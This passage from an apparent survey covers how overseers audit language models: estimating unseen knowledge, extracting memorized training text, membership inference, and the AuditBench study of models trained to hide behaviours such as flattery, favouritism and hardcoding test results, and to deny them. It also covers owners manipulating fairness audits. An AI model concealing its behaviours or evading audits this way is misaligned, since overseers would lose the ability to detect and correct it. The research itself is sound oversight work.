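Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, applied these methods to nine language models. They asked each model 30,000 times to list 20 mathematical theorems, including rare ones. They checked the names against Wikipedia and two mathematical reference sites, merged different names for the same theorem, and counted how often each theorem came up. They then used a smoothed formula of the kind Orlitsky and colleagues had analysed to estimate how many more theorems would appear in a sample 100 times as large.

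Their seen knowledge ratio is the number of theorems seen divided by the estimated total, which includes the unseen ones. These are the results for six of the models:

| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total | Seen knowledge ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 3B | 1,035 | 1,331 | 0.78 |
| GPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 0.59 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 0.60 |
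| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 0.19 |

GPT-3.5 listed more theorems than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o has the higher estimated total. More of GPT-4o's theorems appeared only rarely in its answers, which suggests that further queries would have produced others. Li and colleagues consider the ranking by estimated total more believable, since GPT-4o learned from more text.

To test the estimates, they hid part of the answers and predicted how many new theorems the hidden part contained. The predictions were accurate when the hidden part was up to three times as large as the visible part. But the totals in the table assume an unseen part 100 times as large, and nobody has tested the predictions at that ratio. For 600,000 theorem names, the guarantee by Orlitsky and colleagues allows a typical error of about 6% of the largest possible number of new items at a ratio of 3, leaving out a constant factor.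 At a ratio of 100, it allows about 90%, so always guessing half of the largest possible number would be safer, because that guess can't be off by more than 50%.

Li and colleagues chose 100 because the estimates hardly change once t passes 80. This may look as if the models were running out of theorems, but it follows from the formula. To keep the estimate stable, they used only the theorems that came up at most k times, where k was 6, 8 or 10. As t grows, the weights in the smoothed formula then approach fixed values. For k = 8, the estimated number of unseen theorems approaches

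8n₁ − 28n₂ + 56n₃ − 70n₄ + 56n₅ − 28n₆ + 8n₇ − n₈.

The estimate would level off at this value even if the model could go on naming new theorems forever.

The theorems in one list are also not independent, because a list that already includes the Pythagorean theorem will rarely include it again. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (2026) analyses samples that each contain several items, and shows that dependence between the items adds a separate term to the error.

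A bigger problem is that the estimates may not measure what a model knows. By these estimates, Claude 3.7 Sonnet knows 201 theorems, while Llama 3 3B, a much smaller model, knows 1,331. It is more likely that Claude gave nearly the same list each time than that it knows fewer theorems. The same thing happened when Li and colleagues asked for human diseases. Qwen2.5 7B listed 763, and by the formula's estimate it knew no others, although the reference list has 11,872 and Llama 3 3B had named 1,374.

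The prompt affects the results here too. Clearer instructions increased the estimated totals, and so did asking for 20 theorems at a time instead of 10. The model's knowledge cannot have changed between prompts, so each estimate is of how much the overseer would recover by repeating the same prompt.

### Items that never come up

Good–Turing estimation uses the items seen rarely to estimate how much remains unseen. If a theorem comes up once in 10,000 answers, an overseer needs about 30,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it, and other theorems of similar rarity will already have raised the estimate. But the estimate can't account for items that the model would never include in its answers, because the answers would be the same whether it held none of these items or a million.

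This can happen without any intention to hide something. Gekhman and colleagues found answers inside a model that it never gave in 1,000 attempts at the question. More attempts would have added little. When they asked Mistral 7B who wrote certain books, the last 200 of the 1,000 answers covered only another 0.3% of the probability. The gap could be much wider in a model trained to withhold a subject, because its answers on everything else could still produce a reassuring estimate.

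The loop in GPTKB has the same gap, because it queries the model only about entities that appeared in earlier answers. If a person never appears in the model's answers about other entities, the loop will not reach that person, even if the model would answer a direct question about them.

An overseer who already has a list can therefore do better by asking about each item on it. Li and colleagues identified 2,558 theorem names. Asking a model to state each theorem would take 2,558 queries, less than a tenth of the 30,000 they used, and would also recover theorems that the model can state but does not list. One way to get such a list is to pool the answers of several models, because one model's answers may include items missing from another's.

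## Training passages recovered by repeated sampling

To test whether a model can reproduce a passage, an overseer enters the beginning of the passage and checks whether the model completes it word for word. Language models usually choose each token at random, with likelier tokens chosen more often, so the same prompt can produce different completions, and a passage that does not appear on the first try may appear on the tenth.

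### How many tries one passage takes

The usual test of memorization allows only one try. Researchers give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token training passage, always take the most likely next token, and check whether the output matches the other 50. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) instead measures how many tries it takes to recover the passage with a given probability. A passage is (n, p)-discoverably extractable if n independent tries from the same first half, with each token sampled from the model's predicted probabilities, have a probability of at least p of producing the exact second half at least once.

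Let q be the chance that a single try produces it. One try fails with probability 1 − q, and all n tries fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. This must be no more than 1 − p. Taking logarithms, and remembering that both are negative, gives

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q).

In one example, Pythia 12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, had a 16.2% chance of completing a passage correctly. At that rate, a correct completion takes about 6 tries on average, and 14 tries give a 90% chance of at least one. The usual test, which always picks the most likely token, missed this passage. The first 36 tokens of the second half were each the most likely choice, but the 37th was only the second most likely, so the output diverged from the passage there. Random sampling sometimes picks the correct 37th token, and every token after it is again the most likely.

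When q is small, a 90% chance of success takes about 2.3/q tries, or 2.3 million if q is one in a million. A 99% chance takes only twice as many, so the certainty an overseer wants affects the number of tries much less than q does, which can differ between passages by many orders of magnitude.

### Larger models, repeated text and more tries

Hayes and colleagues applied the formula to 10,000 passages in Pythia's training data, taken from emails of the energy company Enron. With Pythia 2.8B, the usual test recovered 1.3% of the passages, but repeated sampling could eventually recover 9.04%. With Pythia 12B, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. Repeated sampling cannot recover a passage if any of its tokens falls outside the 40 most likely at that point, because the method chose only from those 40.

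Getting near that limit takes a great many tries. With Pythia 2.8B, 500,000 tries per passage were enough to recover 4.4% of the passages with 90% probability, about half of what was possible. The same number of tries would produce only 0.3% of passages from similar emails the model had not seen, so few of the matches can be coincidences.

Random tries improve more on the usual test in larger models. Recovering as many passages as that test with 90% probability took 150 tries per passage for Pythia 1B but only 40 for Pythia 12B, even though the test had recovered four times as many passages from the larger model. Hayes and colleagues also looked for phone numbers that occurred several times in the training data, and recovered more of those with more copies.

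The number of tries can change which of two models seems to have memorized more. Repeated random sampling recovered fewer passages from Pythia 1B than from GPT-Neo 1.3B, but the usual test recovered more from Pythia.

In *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) extended the method to diffusion models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps. They trained a diffusion model and an ordinary left-to-right model, each with 1.1 billion parameters, on the same text and then on the Enron emails. They tested 3,000 email addresses, with 10,000 tries for each. The ordinary model had at least an even chance of producing each of 213 addresses. The diffusion model reached that threshold for 16 addresses when it filled one blank at a time, and for none when it filled them all at once. More tries brought diminishing returns.

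### One query in place of thousands

An overseer who can see token probabilities can calculate q from a single query, instead of estimating it from many tries, or from millions if q is one in a million. The overseer enters the whole passage, reads off the probability the model gave each of the 50 tokens in the second half, given everything before it, and multiplies these probabilities to get q. For the passage with a q of 16.2%, the typical token had a probability of about 96%.

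This shortcut does not work for diffusion models, because they fill the blanks in varying orders and the order affects the probabilities. Luo and colleagues instead averaged over 1,024 patterns of blanks.

It also covers only exact copies. An overseer would usually want to count a passage with a different comma as recovered, but a 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants with up to two tokens replaced. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* that if these variants have a combined probability of one in a thousand, estimating it reliably takes about 100,000 random tries. Their method instead keeps the 20 most likely partial continuations at each token, then adds up the probabilities of the final continuations that are within five edits of the passage. An edit inserts, deletes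 or replaces one token. This takes about as much computation as 20 tries. The total is a lower bound on the probability of producing a near-copy, because the search may discard some near-copies.

For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B had a 14.3% chance of producing an exact copy and at least a 71.6% chance of producing a near-copy. An overseer would need 15 tries for a 90% chance of getting an exact copy and at most two for the same chance of getting a near-copy. The number of passages from the book with at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of a near-copy was 240 for Llama 2 7B, 535 for the 13B version and 4,324 for the 70B version.

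All these savings require the overseer to already have the passage. Without it, the overseer has no probabilities to multiply, and must generate text and work out which parts came from the training data. A call may be enough to check a phone number, but to check ordinary prose, the overseer needs a large collection of likely training text to search.

### Memorized passages that sampling will not reach

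*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) separates whether a model has memorized a passage from whether anyone can extract it, because training on a passage may make the model far more likely to produce it but still so unlikely to do so that nobody could ever sample it.

They compared books in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with later books by the same writers, which the model could not have seen. After removing quotations of older works, they used the highest q of any 50-token passage in the later book as the threshold. They counted a passage in the older book as memorized if its q was above that threshold. The thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹.

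By this measure, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But with 100,000 tries per passage, only 12.3% of the book would have a 95% chance of appearing word for word, or 18.7% if near-copies count. A passage with a q of 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ tries for the same chance, which at a thousand tries per second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. An overseer who can only sample would miss more than four fifths of the memorized text, and Good–Turing estimation could not reveal the gap. An overseer with token probabilities and a copy of the book needs only one query per passage to find the memorized text.

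The comparison with unseen text matters most for short passages. OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, correctly completed 7.54% of Wikipedia passages from its training data when the missing part was 10 tokens long. But it would also complete about 1.84% of passages from articles written after its training, so roughly a quarter of the apparent successes could be good guesses. When the missing part was 50 tokens long, the figures were 0.74% for training passages and at most 0.04% for unseen ones.

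Morris and colleagues are more sceptical of extraction as evidence. They found that small models trained on enough text without duplicates completed training passages no more often than unseen ones, and they attributed all the successes to generalization. Cooper and colleagues object that the supposedly unseen text may have included near-copies of training text. The two results also concern different material. Morris and colleagues removed repeated text, while a bestseller probably appears in training data many times, in whole or in quotation. Extraction can therefore be good evidence that a model was trained on the bestseller, but poor evidence that it was trained on a page that occurred only once.

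### Whether a document was in the training data

Membership inference tests whether a document was in the training data, which can be much easier than recovering its text. On some of the models that Morris and colleagues trained, it scored 0.97 out of 1 even though no passage was extractable. However, they predict that their test, which relies on how well the model predicts a text, will do no better than guessing once a model has trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter. The 8-billion-parameter model they cite trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

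Recent tests on general training data mostly support this prediction. *CheckMIABench* (2026) reports that none of the methods tried on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters was significantly better than chance. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tried 18 methods on the OLMo 2 models, and the best had an average AUC of 0.68. Detection improved with model size up to 13 billion parameters but not beyond. Curated mathematics problems were much easier to detect than other text.

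A good score can also be misleading. Shi and colleagues matched the documents inside and outside the training set for quality, date and vocabulary. When they used poorly matched documents instead, the AUC of some methods changed by as much as 0.42. An overseer who compares old articles with new ones may therefore be measuring the articles' age rather than whether the model was trained on them.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran the most controlled experiment, in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage of OLMo 2 1B's training, but added one document from each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents, choosing between the two by coin toss. The published model had trained on the same data in the same order without the added documents, so it served as the control.

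Even with this ideal comparison, a document inserted once was hard to identify. The AUC was 0.767, but at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of documents that were not in the training set, the basic score identified only 3.8% of the inserted ones. A refined score, with a separate threshold for each type of source, raised this to 31.4%. An overseer who used the basic score on 10,000 documents, 1,000 of them from the training set, would correctly flag 38 and wrongly flag 90.

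One difficulty is that training on a document also makes similar documents more predictable. Scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues had not inserted became more predictable because the model had trained on other papers. This shared gain was nearly twice the extra gain from inserting a particular paper.

Three things make membership easier to detect:

- **Repetition.** Most papers became identifiable at the same 1% threshold once Banaei and colleagues had inserted them somewhere between four and eight times.
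- **Fine-tuning**, or further training on a small dataset. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, identified 66.3% of training texts at a 1% rate of false alarms, using GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. Their method runs the text through two models once each.
- **Asking about a collection.** With 13 pairs of documents, Banaei and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting that one document from each pair was in the training data, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

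The last result works like averaging noisy counts, because each document provides weak evidence but the errors partly cancel. The overseer still has to query every document, and gets a reliable answer only about the group. The test also needs similar documents from outside the training set and a model to compare with. With a model trained on the same data in a different order, which was nearly as good as the ideal comparison, the test needed 14 pairs. With the public version from before the 50-billion-token stage, it needed 87.

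The evidence weakened only a little when Banaei and colleagues put both models through the later training that turns OLMo 2 into a chatbot, with 89% of the average effect remaining. The loss was larger within the 50-billion-token stage, where documents inserted early kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end.

### Books from commercial models

Commercial models usually return text without token probabilities, so an overseer has to judge them by their output. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four models from 2025 on thirteen books. They measured the share of each book that the models reproduced in order, counting only nearly exact stretches of at least 100 words. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

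| Model | Continuation queries | Cost | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 480 | $119.97 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 171 | $2.44 | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 52 | $8.16 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31 | $1.37 | 4.0% |

The counts leave out the queries that started each run. The settings differed between models, so the table is not a ranking of how much they memorized.

Most other runs recovered 10% of a book or less, and more queries did not guarantee success. For *A Game of Thrones*, 195 continuation queries to Grok 3 cost $42.36 and recovered 1.3% of the book. A low share is weak evidence that a model has not memorized a book, because sampling can miss much of the memorized text, as it did with *The Da Vinci Code*.

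The successful runs needed few queries because most of the text came out on the first try. The 4.0% recovered from GPT-4.1 was about 3,200 words, so the whole book has roughly 80,000. Each query to Grok 3 recovered about 1,100 words. When a model has memorized a text this well, the number of queries depends on the length of the book and of the answers, and the formula for repeated tries hardly matters.

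### A floor for recovering everything

Even if every try succeeded, the counting bound would set a minimum number of answers for recovering everything a model has memorized. That minimum depends on how much the model can store.

Morris and colleagues measured storage by training models on sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token takes 11 bits to specify, so each sequence takes 704. If a trained model's predictions reduce that to 100 bits, the model must hold the other 604. They added up these savings over the whole dataset and enlarged the dataset until the total stopped rising. For models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, it levelled off at the 3.6 bits per parameter mentioned earlier. Doubling the parameters' numerical precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the additional space went unused.

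At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold 28.8 billion bits. A 1,000-token answer carries at most 17,000 bits, so recovering everything the model holds would take at least about 1.7 million answers.

Other measurements give lower capacities. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applies the same approach to another family of small models and arrives at about 0.8 bits per parameter. Li cites an earlier estimate of 2 bits, based on artificial facts. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) also reports 2 bits per parameter for one small add-on to a language model, but as a minimum, because training was short and partly learned sequences did not count. The floor changes in proportion:

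| Bits per parameter | Bits in 8 billion parameters | Fewest 1,000-token answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.4 billion | 380,000 |
| 2 | 16 billion | 940,000 |
| 3.6 | 28.8 billion | 1.7 million |

This calculation gives a minimum number of answers but no way to achieve it, because nobody knows which questions would make every answer carry 17,000 new bits. The answers would have to look like random tokens and never repeat anything an earlier answer had revealed. If each token carried 3 new bits instead of 17, the minimum at 3.6 bits per parameter would be 9.6 million answers.

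The capacity figure is also uncertain, because the largest model Morris and colleagues measured had 20 million parameters. Applying the rate to a model with 8 billion parameters means extrapolating by a factor of 400.

The floor would fall to 14 answers if the model returned a 16-bit probability for each of the 131,072 tokens in its vocabulary, because each position in an answer could then carry up to 2.1 million bits. An overseer with a copy of the weights already has all the bits and needs no answers, but would still have to work out what the bits mean.

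## AuditBench: finding behaviours that models were trained to hide

Recovering everything a large model has memorized could take more than a million answers. A single hidden behaviour takes only a few bits to specify, but an overseer who does not know what to look for may still search for a long time. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained 56 language models to have a hidden behaviour and not to admit it when asked. They then measured how often an AI agent, acting as the overseer, could find out what each model was hiding.

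### Fourteen behaviours and four kinds of training

Each model has one of 14 behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in particular situations. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and responds normally to everybody else. Another expresses scepticism about AI regulation only when the conversation is about specific laws.

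Sheshadri and colleagues implanted each behaviour in two versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They trained one version on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the other on 40,000 invented documents about tests that revealed the behaviour in a fictional model called PRISM-4. During the audits, every model has a standing instruction that it is PRISM-4.

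In their summary of the project, Sheshadri and colleagues report that the document-trained models initially described their own behaviour in response to about 51% of test prompts, and the conversation-trained models in response to about 9%. To suppress these confessions, they used another model to elicit confessions, removed the admissions from the answers, and trained the models further with one of two methods. Supervised fine-tuning uses only the cleaned answers. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) also uses the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, and it suppressed them more thoroughly. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of implanting them and two ways of suppressing confessions gives 56 models.

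Models that conceal nothing seem much easier to catch. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three models to sabotage Anthropic but not to hide it. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three and flagged neither of two harmless models.

### What the agent could do

The investigating agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It chats with the target model and can add to the target's standing instructions. Once it has written 25,000 tokens, not counting what its tools return, it has to name ten possible behaviours. The run succeeds if another model, which is given the correct answer, judges at least one of the ten to be right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model with each choice of tools, for a total of 896 runs per choice.

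AuditBench tested 12 tools in addition to chat. With one, the target continues an answer that the agent began. With another, it writes the user's next message instead of the assistant's. With a third, it continues plain text outside any conversation. Training against confessions mostly affects what a model writes as the assistant, so these three formats may get around it.

Each of these three tools also has a batch version, in which a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts and the agent receives all the responses at once. Another tool gives the agent the results of Petri, an auditing program that runs conversations based on a fixed set of scenarios, many about sabotage. The remaining five tools read or change the target's internal activations.

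| Tool in addition to chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Opening words, user's message or plain text, one prompt at a time | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Opening words, in batches | 51.6% |
| User's message, in batches | 53.2% |
| Plain text, in batches | 58.0% |
| Results of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

The comparison does not fix the number of queries, because the 25,000-token limit applies only to what the agent writes. One batch can return 100 answers, while agents often used a tool only five to ten times before going back to ordinary chat. Some of the gain from batches may therefore come from asking more questions. But asking more questions is not enough to improve results. Petri ran about 318 conversations of up to 15 turns with each target, and the agent did worse when given the 50 most suspicious of these than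 with chat alone.

Success also depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the target. On document-trained models, runs using batches of plain text found the behaviour 86.6% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 82.6% after KTO. The tool's overall rate of 58.0% implies a rate of only about 31% on conversation-trained models. It probably works better on document-trained models because continuing a text resembles their training. The conversation-trained models with KTO were the hardest targets. The average success rate on them across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

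### Four bits without a list

Identifying one of 14 behaviours takes log₂ 14, or about 3.8 bits, so four truthful yes/no answers are enough. An overseer who has the list and may name ten behaviours needs only one answer, because they can ask whether the behaviour is in the first half of the list and then name all seven in the correct half. If they asked nothing and named ten at random from the list, they would include the right one 71% of the time. The agent succeeded in 58.0% of runs with the best tool and in just over a third with chat alone.

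The agent did worse than picking at random from the list because it did not have the list, and had to come up with the behaviour from everything a language model might do. The 3.8 bits measure only the choice among known possibilities and leave out coming up with those possibilities.

An overseer with a list of the 14 possible behaviours would not need the model to answer honestly. To check that each model showed its behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues held 50 short conversations designed to bring it out. Doing the same for all 14 behaviours would take 700 conversations per model, and the overseer could compare the results with those from the original Llama. Without a list, nobody can calculate the number needed, because it depends on how soon the overseer thinks of a situation that brings out the behaviour.

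An overseer may have to ask a great many ordinary questions before that situation arises. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, measured how often 14 of the AuditBench models showed their behaviour in answers to general requests. The share ranged from about 0.01% for the model that favours Anthropic's researchers to over 80% for the one that flatters users. The lower rate is one in 10,000, the same as for the rare theorem in the earlier example, so an overseer could read tens of thousands of answers before seeing the behaviour once, and might not recognise it. But an overseer who happened to mention working at Anthropic could see it within a few answers.

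Prasanna and colleagues also tested a more direct approach. They asked the models questions such as what makes them different from other assistants, and told them not to deny having a goal. They then gave another model a random selection of the answers and asked it to name the hidden behaviour without a list of candidates. It got at least the topic right in 38% of cases when given three answers and in 80% when given 20. The models being questioned were document-trained models with supervised fine-tuning, the easiest group to audit.

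The same instruction makes harmless models invent goals. When Prasanna and colleagues supplied 50 answers from the original Llama, the auditing model reached the correct conclusion, that there was no hidden behaviour, in only 8% of cases. It usually reported that Llama was trying to keep users engaged. An overseer who uses such pressure needs answers from an unmodified model for comparison.

### Secrets of a known kind

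Knowing what kind of secret to look for makes the task much easier. In their October 2025 study of models with secret knowledge, Cywiński and colleagues gave the auditor this information. They used three settings:

- **A secret word.** The model gives hints about a word, such as "gold", but never says it.
- **An encoded instruction.** The prompt contains an instruction in Base64, a standard code that represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The model follows the instruction, for example by replying in Polish, but does not reveal what it was.
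- **The user's gender.** The model gives advice that suits a man or a woman but denies knowing which the user is.

The auditors were small models with 4 or 8 billion parameters. They got one guess at the word or the gender and five at the instruction. Each saw one exchange with the target, plus one more response when testing a black-box method.

That response was usually enough to reveal the gender or the instruction. The auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time when the target continued an answer that began with words like "My secret is", or wrote the user's side of the conversation. Guessing gets the gender right half the time. Tools that read the target's activations did less well, partly because a model can refuse a question without drawing on its secret. Neither making the output more random nor filling the prompt with examples of assistants revealing secrets helped much.

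When the auditor asked directly about the secret word, almost nothing worked. Cywiński and colleagues explain that the training had strongly suppressed that English word. Success improved notably when they had the target give the word in another language. The auditor knew exactly what it was looking for but still needed a form of question that the training had not covered.

### Why more runs help unevenly

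An overseer whose first attempt fails can run the agent again. If every chat-only run had the same 35.5% chance of success, seven runs would find the behaviour with a probability of 95%. But the chance varies enormously between behaviours, as these examples show:

| Behaviour | Successful chat-only runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds information from users who might harm animals | 60 of 64 | 2 |
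| Agrees with users even when they are wrong | 17 of 64 | 10 |
| Is sceptical of AI regulation | 1 of 16 | 47 |

The last column assumes that runs are independent. The first two rows each combine four models, which may differ, and the third covers one model. The single success in the third row is weak evidence, since the true chance of success could be anywhere from under 1% to about 30%.

Changing the tool helped far more than repetition could. On the model that is sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with batches of opening words and in 15 of 16 with batches of plain text. The agent rarely found the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers through plain chat, but with batches of user messages it did so in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. The target models had written messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which gave the agent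 the idea of comparing how the models treated people from different companies.

Tools that do worse on average can still be worth adding. With Petri's results, the agent found the excessive agreement in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using chat alone, but it found the concern for animals in only 37, compared with 60. If runs are independent, two chat-only runs would detect the excessive agreement 46% of the time, but one chat-only run and one run with Petri's results would detect it 74% of the time. The mixed pair would detect the concern for animals 97% of the time. However, Petri requires many more queries.

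*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an earlier Anthropic agent that also benefited from pooling runs of the same kind. A single agent identified another model's hidden goal in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its early ideas. Combining the findings of many agents working in parallel raised the rate to 42%. At a 13% success rate, four independent runs would include at least one success 43% of the time, so running many agents helped less than their number suggests.

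Pooling has another drawback outside a benchmark. Forty-seven runs would produce up to 470 guesses, and a real overseer has no answer key, so somebody would have to test each plausible guess with further queries.

### Good evidence that does not help

A tool can produce clear evidence of a behaviour without making the agent more successful. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an add-on that makes models describe their own trained behaviours. It produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 AuditBench models (89%), but the agent that used it succeeded in only 59% of runs. The add-on also produces many false descriptions, so the agent has to work out which descriptions to believe.

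Sheshadri and colleagues found three reasons for this gap. The simplest is that agents underuse good tools. In two thirds of the runs where the agent could request plain-text continuations one prompt at a time, it never did. When it could write the opening words of an answer, it often chose words that the target would probably have produced anyway. Batches help because they supply many varied prompts even if the agent doesn't persist.

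Tools can also distract the agent from questions that would have worked. Runs that read Petri's summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as chat-only runs. Half of the runs with summaries used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which is not among the 14 behaviours. Changing a target's activations to make it more honest often led it to admit to faults it did not have, which the agent then investigated.

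Finally, the agent can see the right evidence and draw the wrong conclusion. One model becomes more and more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents took it for an attempt to please the user. Another model writes programs that contain the expected test results instead of solving the problem. An activation-reading tool pointed to programming problems and their input and output formats, but the agents asked only general questions about puzzles and code. An agent that had thought of either behaviour could easily have checked for it.

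### How far planted behaviours resemble real ones

Sheshadri and colleagues caution that behaviours implanted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that develop gradually. Cywiński and colleagues ran into a related problem in an earlier draft, where they trained the secret-word models without adding unrelated conversations. This made the tools that read activations look unrealistically effective.

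The main results also come from a single base model, Llama 3.3 70B, though Sheshadri and colleagues released versions based on Qwen3 14B as well. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, filtered the Qwen versions by how clearly they showed the stated behaviour compared with the original Qwen model, then tested seven. Missing a behaviour that hardly appears cannot fairly count against an agent. An agent can also find a real flaw that Llama already had, which counts as a failure because nobody implanted it.

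An error in the training data for the first release caused some KTO models to continue past the end of their answers and make up the user's reply. Sheshadri and colleagues retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. The success rate for chat alone changed little, from about 37% to 35.5%. The agent is another limitation, since a more capable model than Claude Haiku 4.5 might ask better questions and use its tools better.

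Concealment is harder to study when researchers did not plant it, because the truth is usually unknown. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) describes an exception in Chinese models whose developers trained them to censor political subjects. The models often give false answers about events such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, but sometimes answer correctly, so they must contain some of the relevant facts. Casademunt and colleagues asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions about censored subjects and compared the answers with more than 1,500 facts from an uncensored model.

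Continuing plain text was again among the most effective methods. Putting examples of truthful answers in the prompt also worked well, although examples of revealed secrets had done little in the study of planted secrets. An overseer therefore cannot assume that the method that works best on a planted secret will also work best on a real one. None of the methods Casademunt and colleagues tried eliminated the false answers.

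## Audits in which the answers are chosen to mislead

Sheshadri and colleagues fixed the behaviours in AuditBench before the agent asked its first question. A company under investigation can choose its answers after seeing the questions, or change its model once the overseer has left. Research on how much harder this makes the overseer's task is most advanced for fairness audits, in which a regulator checks whether a classifier, such as a program that approves loans, treats two groups of people differently.

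### An estimate that survives a change of model

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, measure fairness by demographic parity, the share of one group that the classifier approves minus the share of the other. If it approves 60% of men and 50% of women, the gap is 10 percentage points. The overseer knows each applicant's group, chooses which applicants to submit to the company that owns the model, and gets a yes or no for each.

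If the owner answers honestly, random sampling is enough to estimate the gap between the groups. With about 770 applicants sampled from each group, the estimate is within five percentage points of the true gap 95% of the time, however many applicants there are in total. The number of queries grows as 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error, so getting within one point takes 25 times as many.

However, the answers cover only the applicants in the sample. After the audit, the owner can switch to a model that treats those applicants the same and everybody else differently, and repeating the same questions would not reveal the switch. Yan and Zhang therefore define a stronger guarantee. Let H be the class of models the owner might use, such as all linear classifiers. The models in H that agree with every answer so far form the version space. An estimate μ̂ is ε-manipulation-proof if

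|μ(h) − μ̂| ≤ ε for every model h in the version space,

where μ(h) is the gap for model h. To get such an estimate, the overseer keeps asking until the largest and smallest gaps in the version space are at most 2ε apart, then takes the midpoint. The guarantee also covers an owner who builds a model just for the audit, provided that the model it really uses is in H and agrees with the answers.

Yan and Zhang give an example in which this guarantee requires very many queries. One group has a single member, whom every model in H rejects. The other has n members, and H contains a model for every possible way of approving or rejecting them. The gap is therefore the share of the n members that the model approves, and the permitted error is ¼.

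With an honest owner, 24 random queries give a 90% chance of an estimate within ¼ of the true gap, whatever n is. If the overseer wants a manipulation-proof estimate and the audited model rejects everybody, the version space after k queries still contains a model that rejects the other n − k members and one that approves them all. Their gaps are 0 and (n − k)/n, which are no more than ½ apart only once k reaches n/2. The overseer therefore needs 5,000 queries for 10,000 members and 500,000 for a million.

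Sampling works with an honest owner because the model's treatment of all n members was fixed before the overseer drew the sample, so the members outside the sample resemble those in it. A strategic owner can decide how to treat the others after seeing the sample. The overseer can then infer one answer from another only if the class H rules out some combinations of answers. In this example H allows every combination, so each query fixes the treatment of only one person.

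The guarantee can require few queries when the overseer knows that the model belongs to a narrower class. Suppose the overseer knows that the model approves everyone whose income is above some cut-off. With 10,000 applicants sorted by income, the overseer can find the cut-off by repeated halving, using 14 adaptive queries. The owner can then no longer change any decision without contradicting an answer.

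For any finite class, Yan and Zhang describe the best deterministic strategy by treating the audit as a game. At each step, the overseer asks about the applicant whose less helpful answer would leave the fewest queries still to make. Under standard assumptions, nobody can compute this strategy efficiently for large classes, even approximately. Yan and Zhang also offer a practical randomized method, which needs somewhat more queries and requires training many models from the class.

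### Models that can fit any answers

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, asked whether clever questions still help when the model is very flexible. If H contains every possible set of decisions, they proved that the distance between the largest and smallest gaps in the version space is

2 − (a + b),

where a and b are the shares of the two groups that the overseer has asked about. Before the audit the distance is 2, because the gap can be anywhere from −1 to 1. The formula contains neither the answers nor the identities of the people in the sample. No choice of questions, adaptive or not, can therefore beat a random sample with the same number of people from each group.

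After the overseer asks about 10% of each group, the distance is still 1.8. The overseer would have to ask about 95% of each group to guarantee an estimate within five points. The same is true for an overseer who does not know the model's class, because they cannot rule out any set of decisions.

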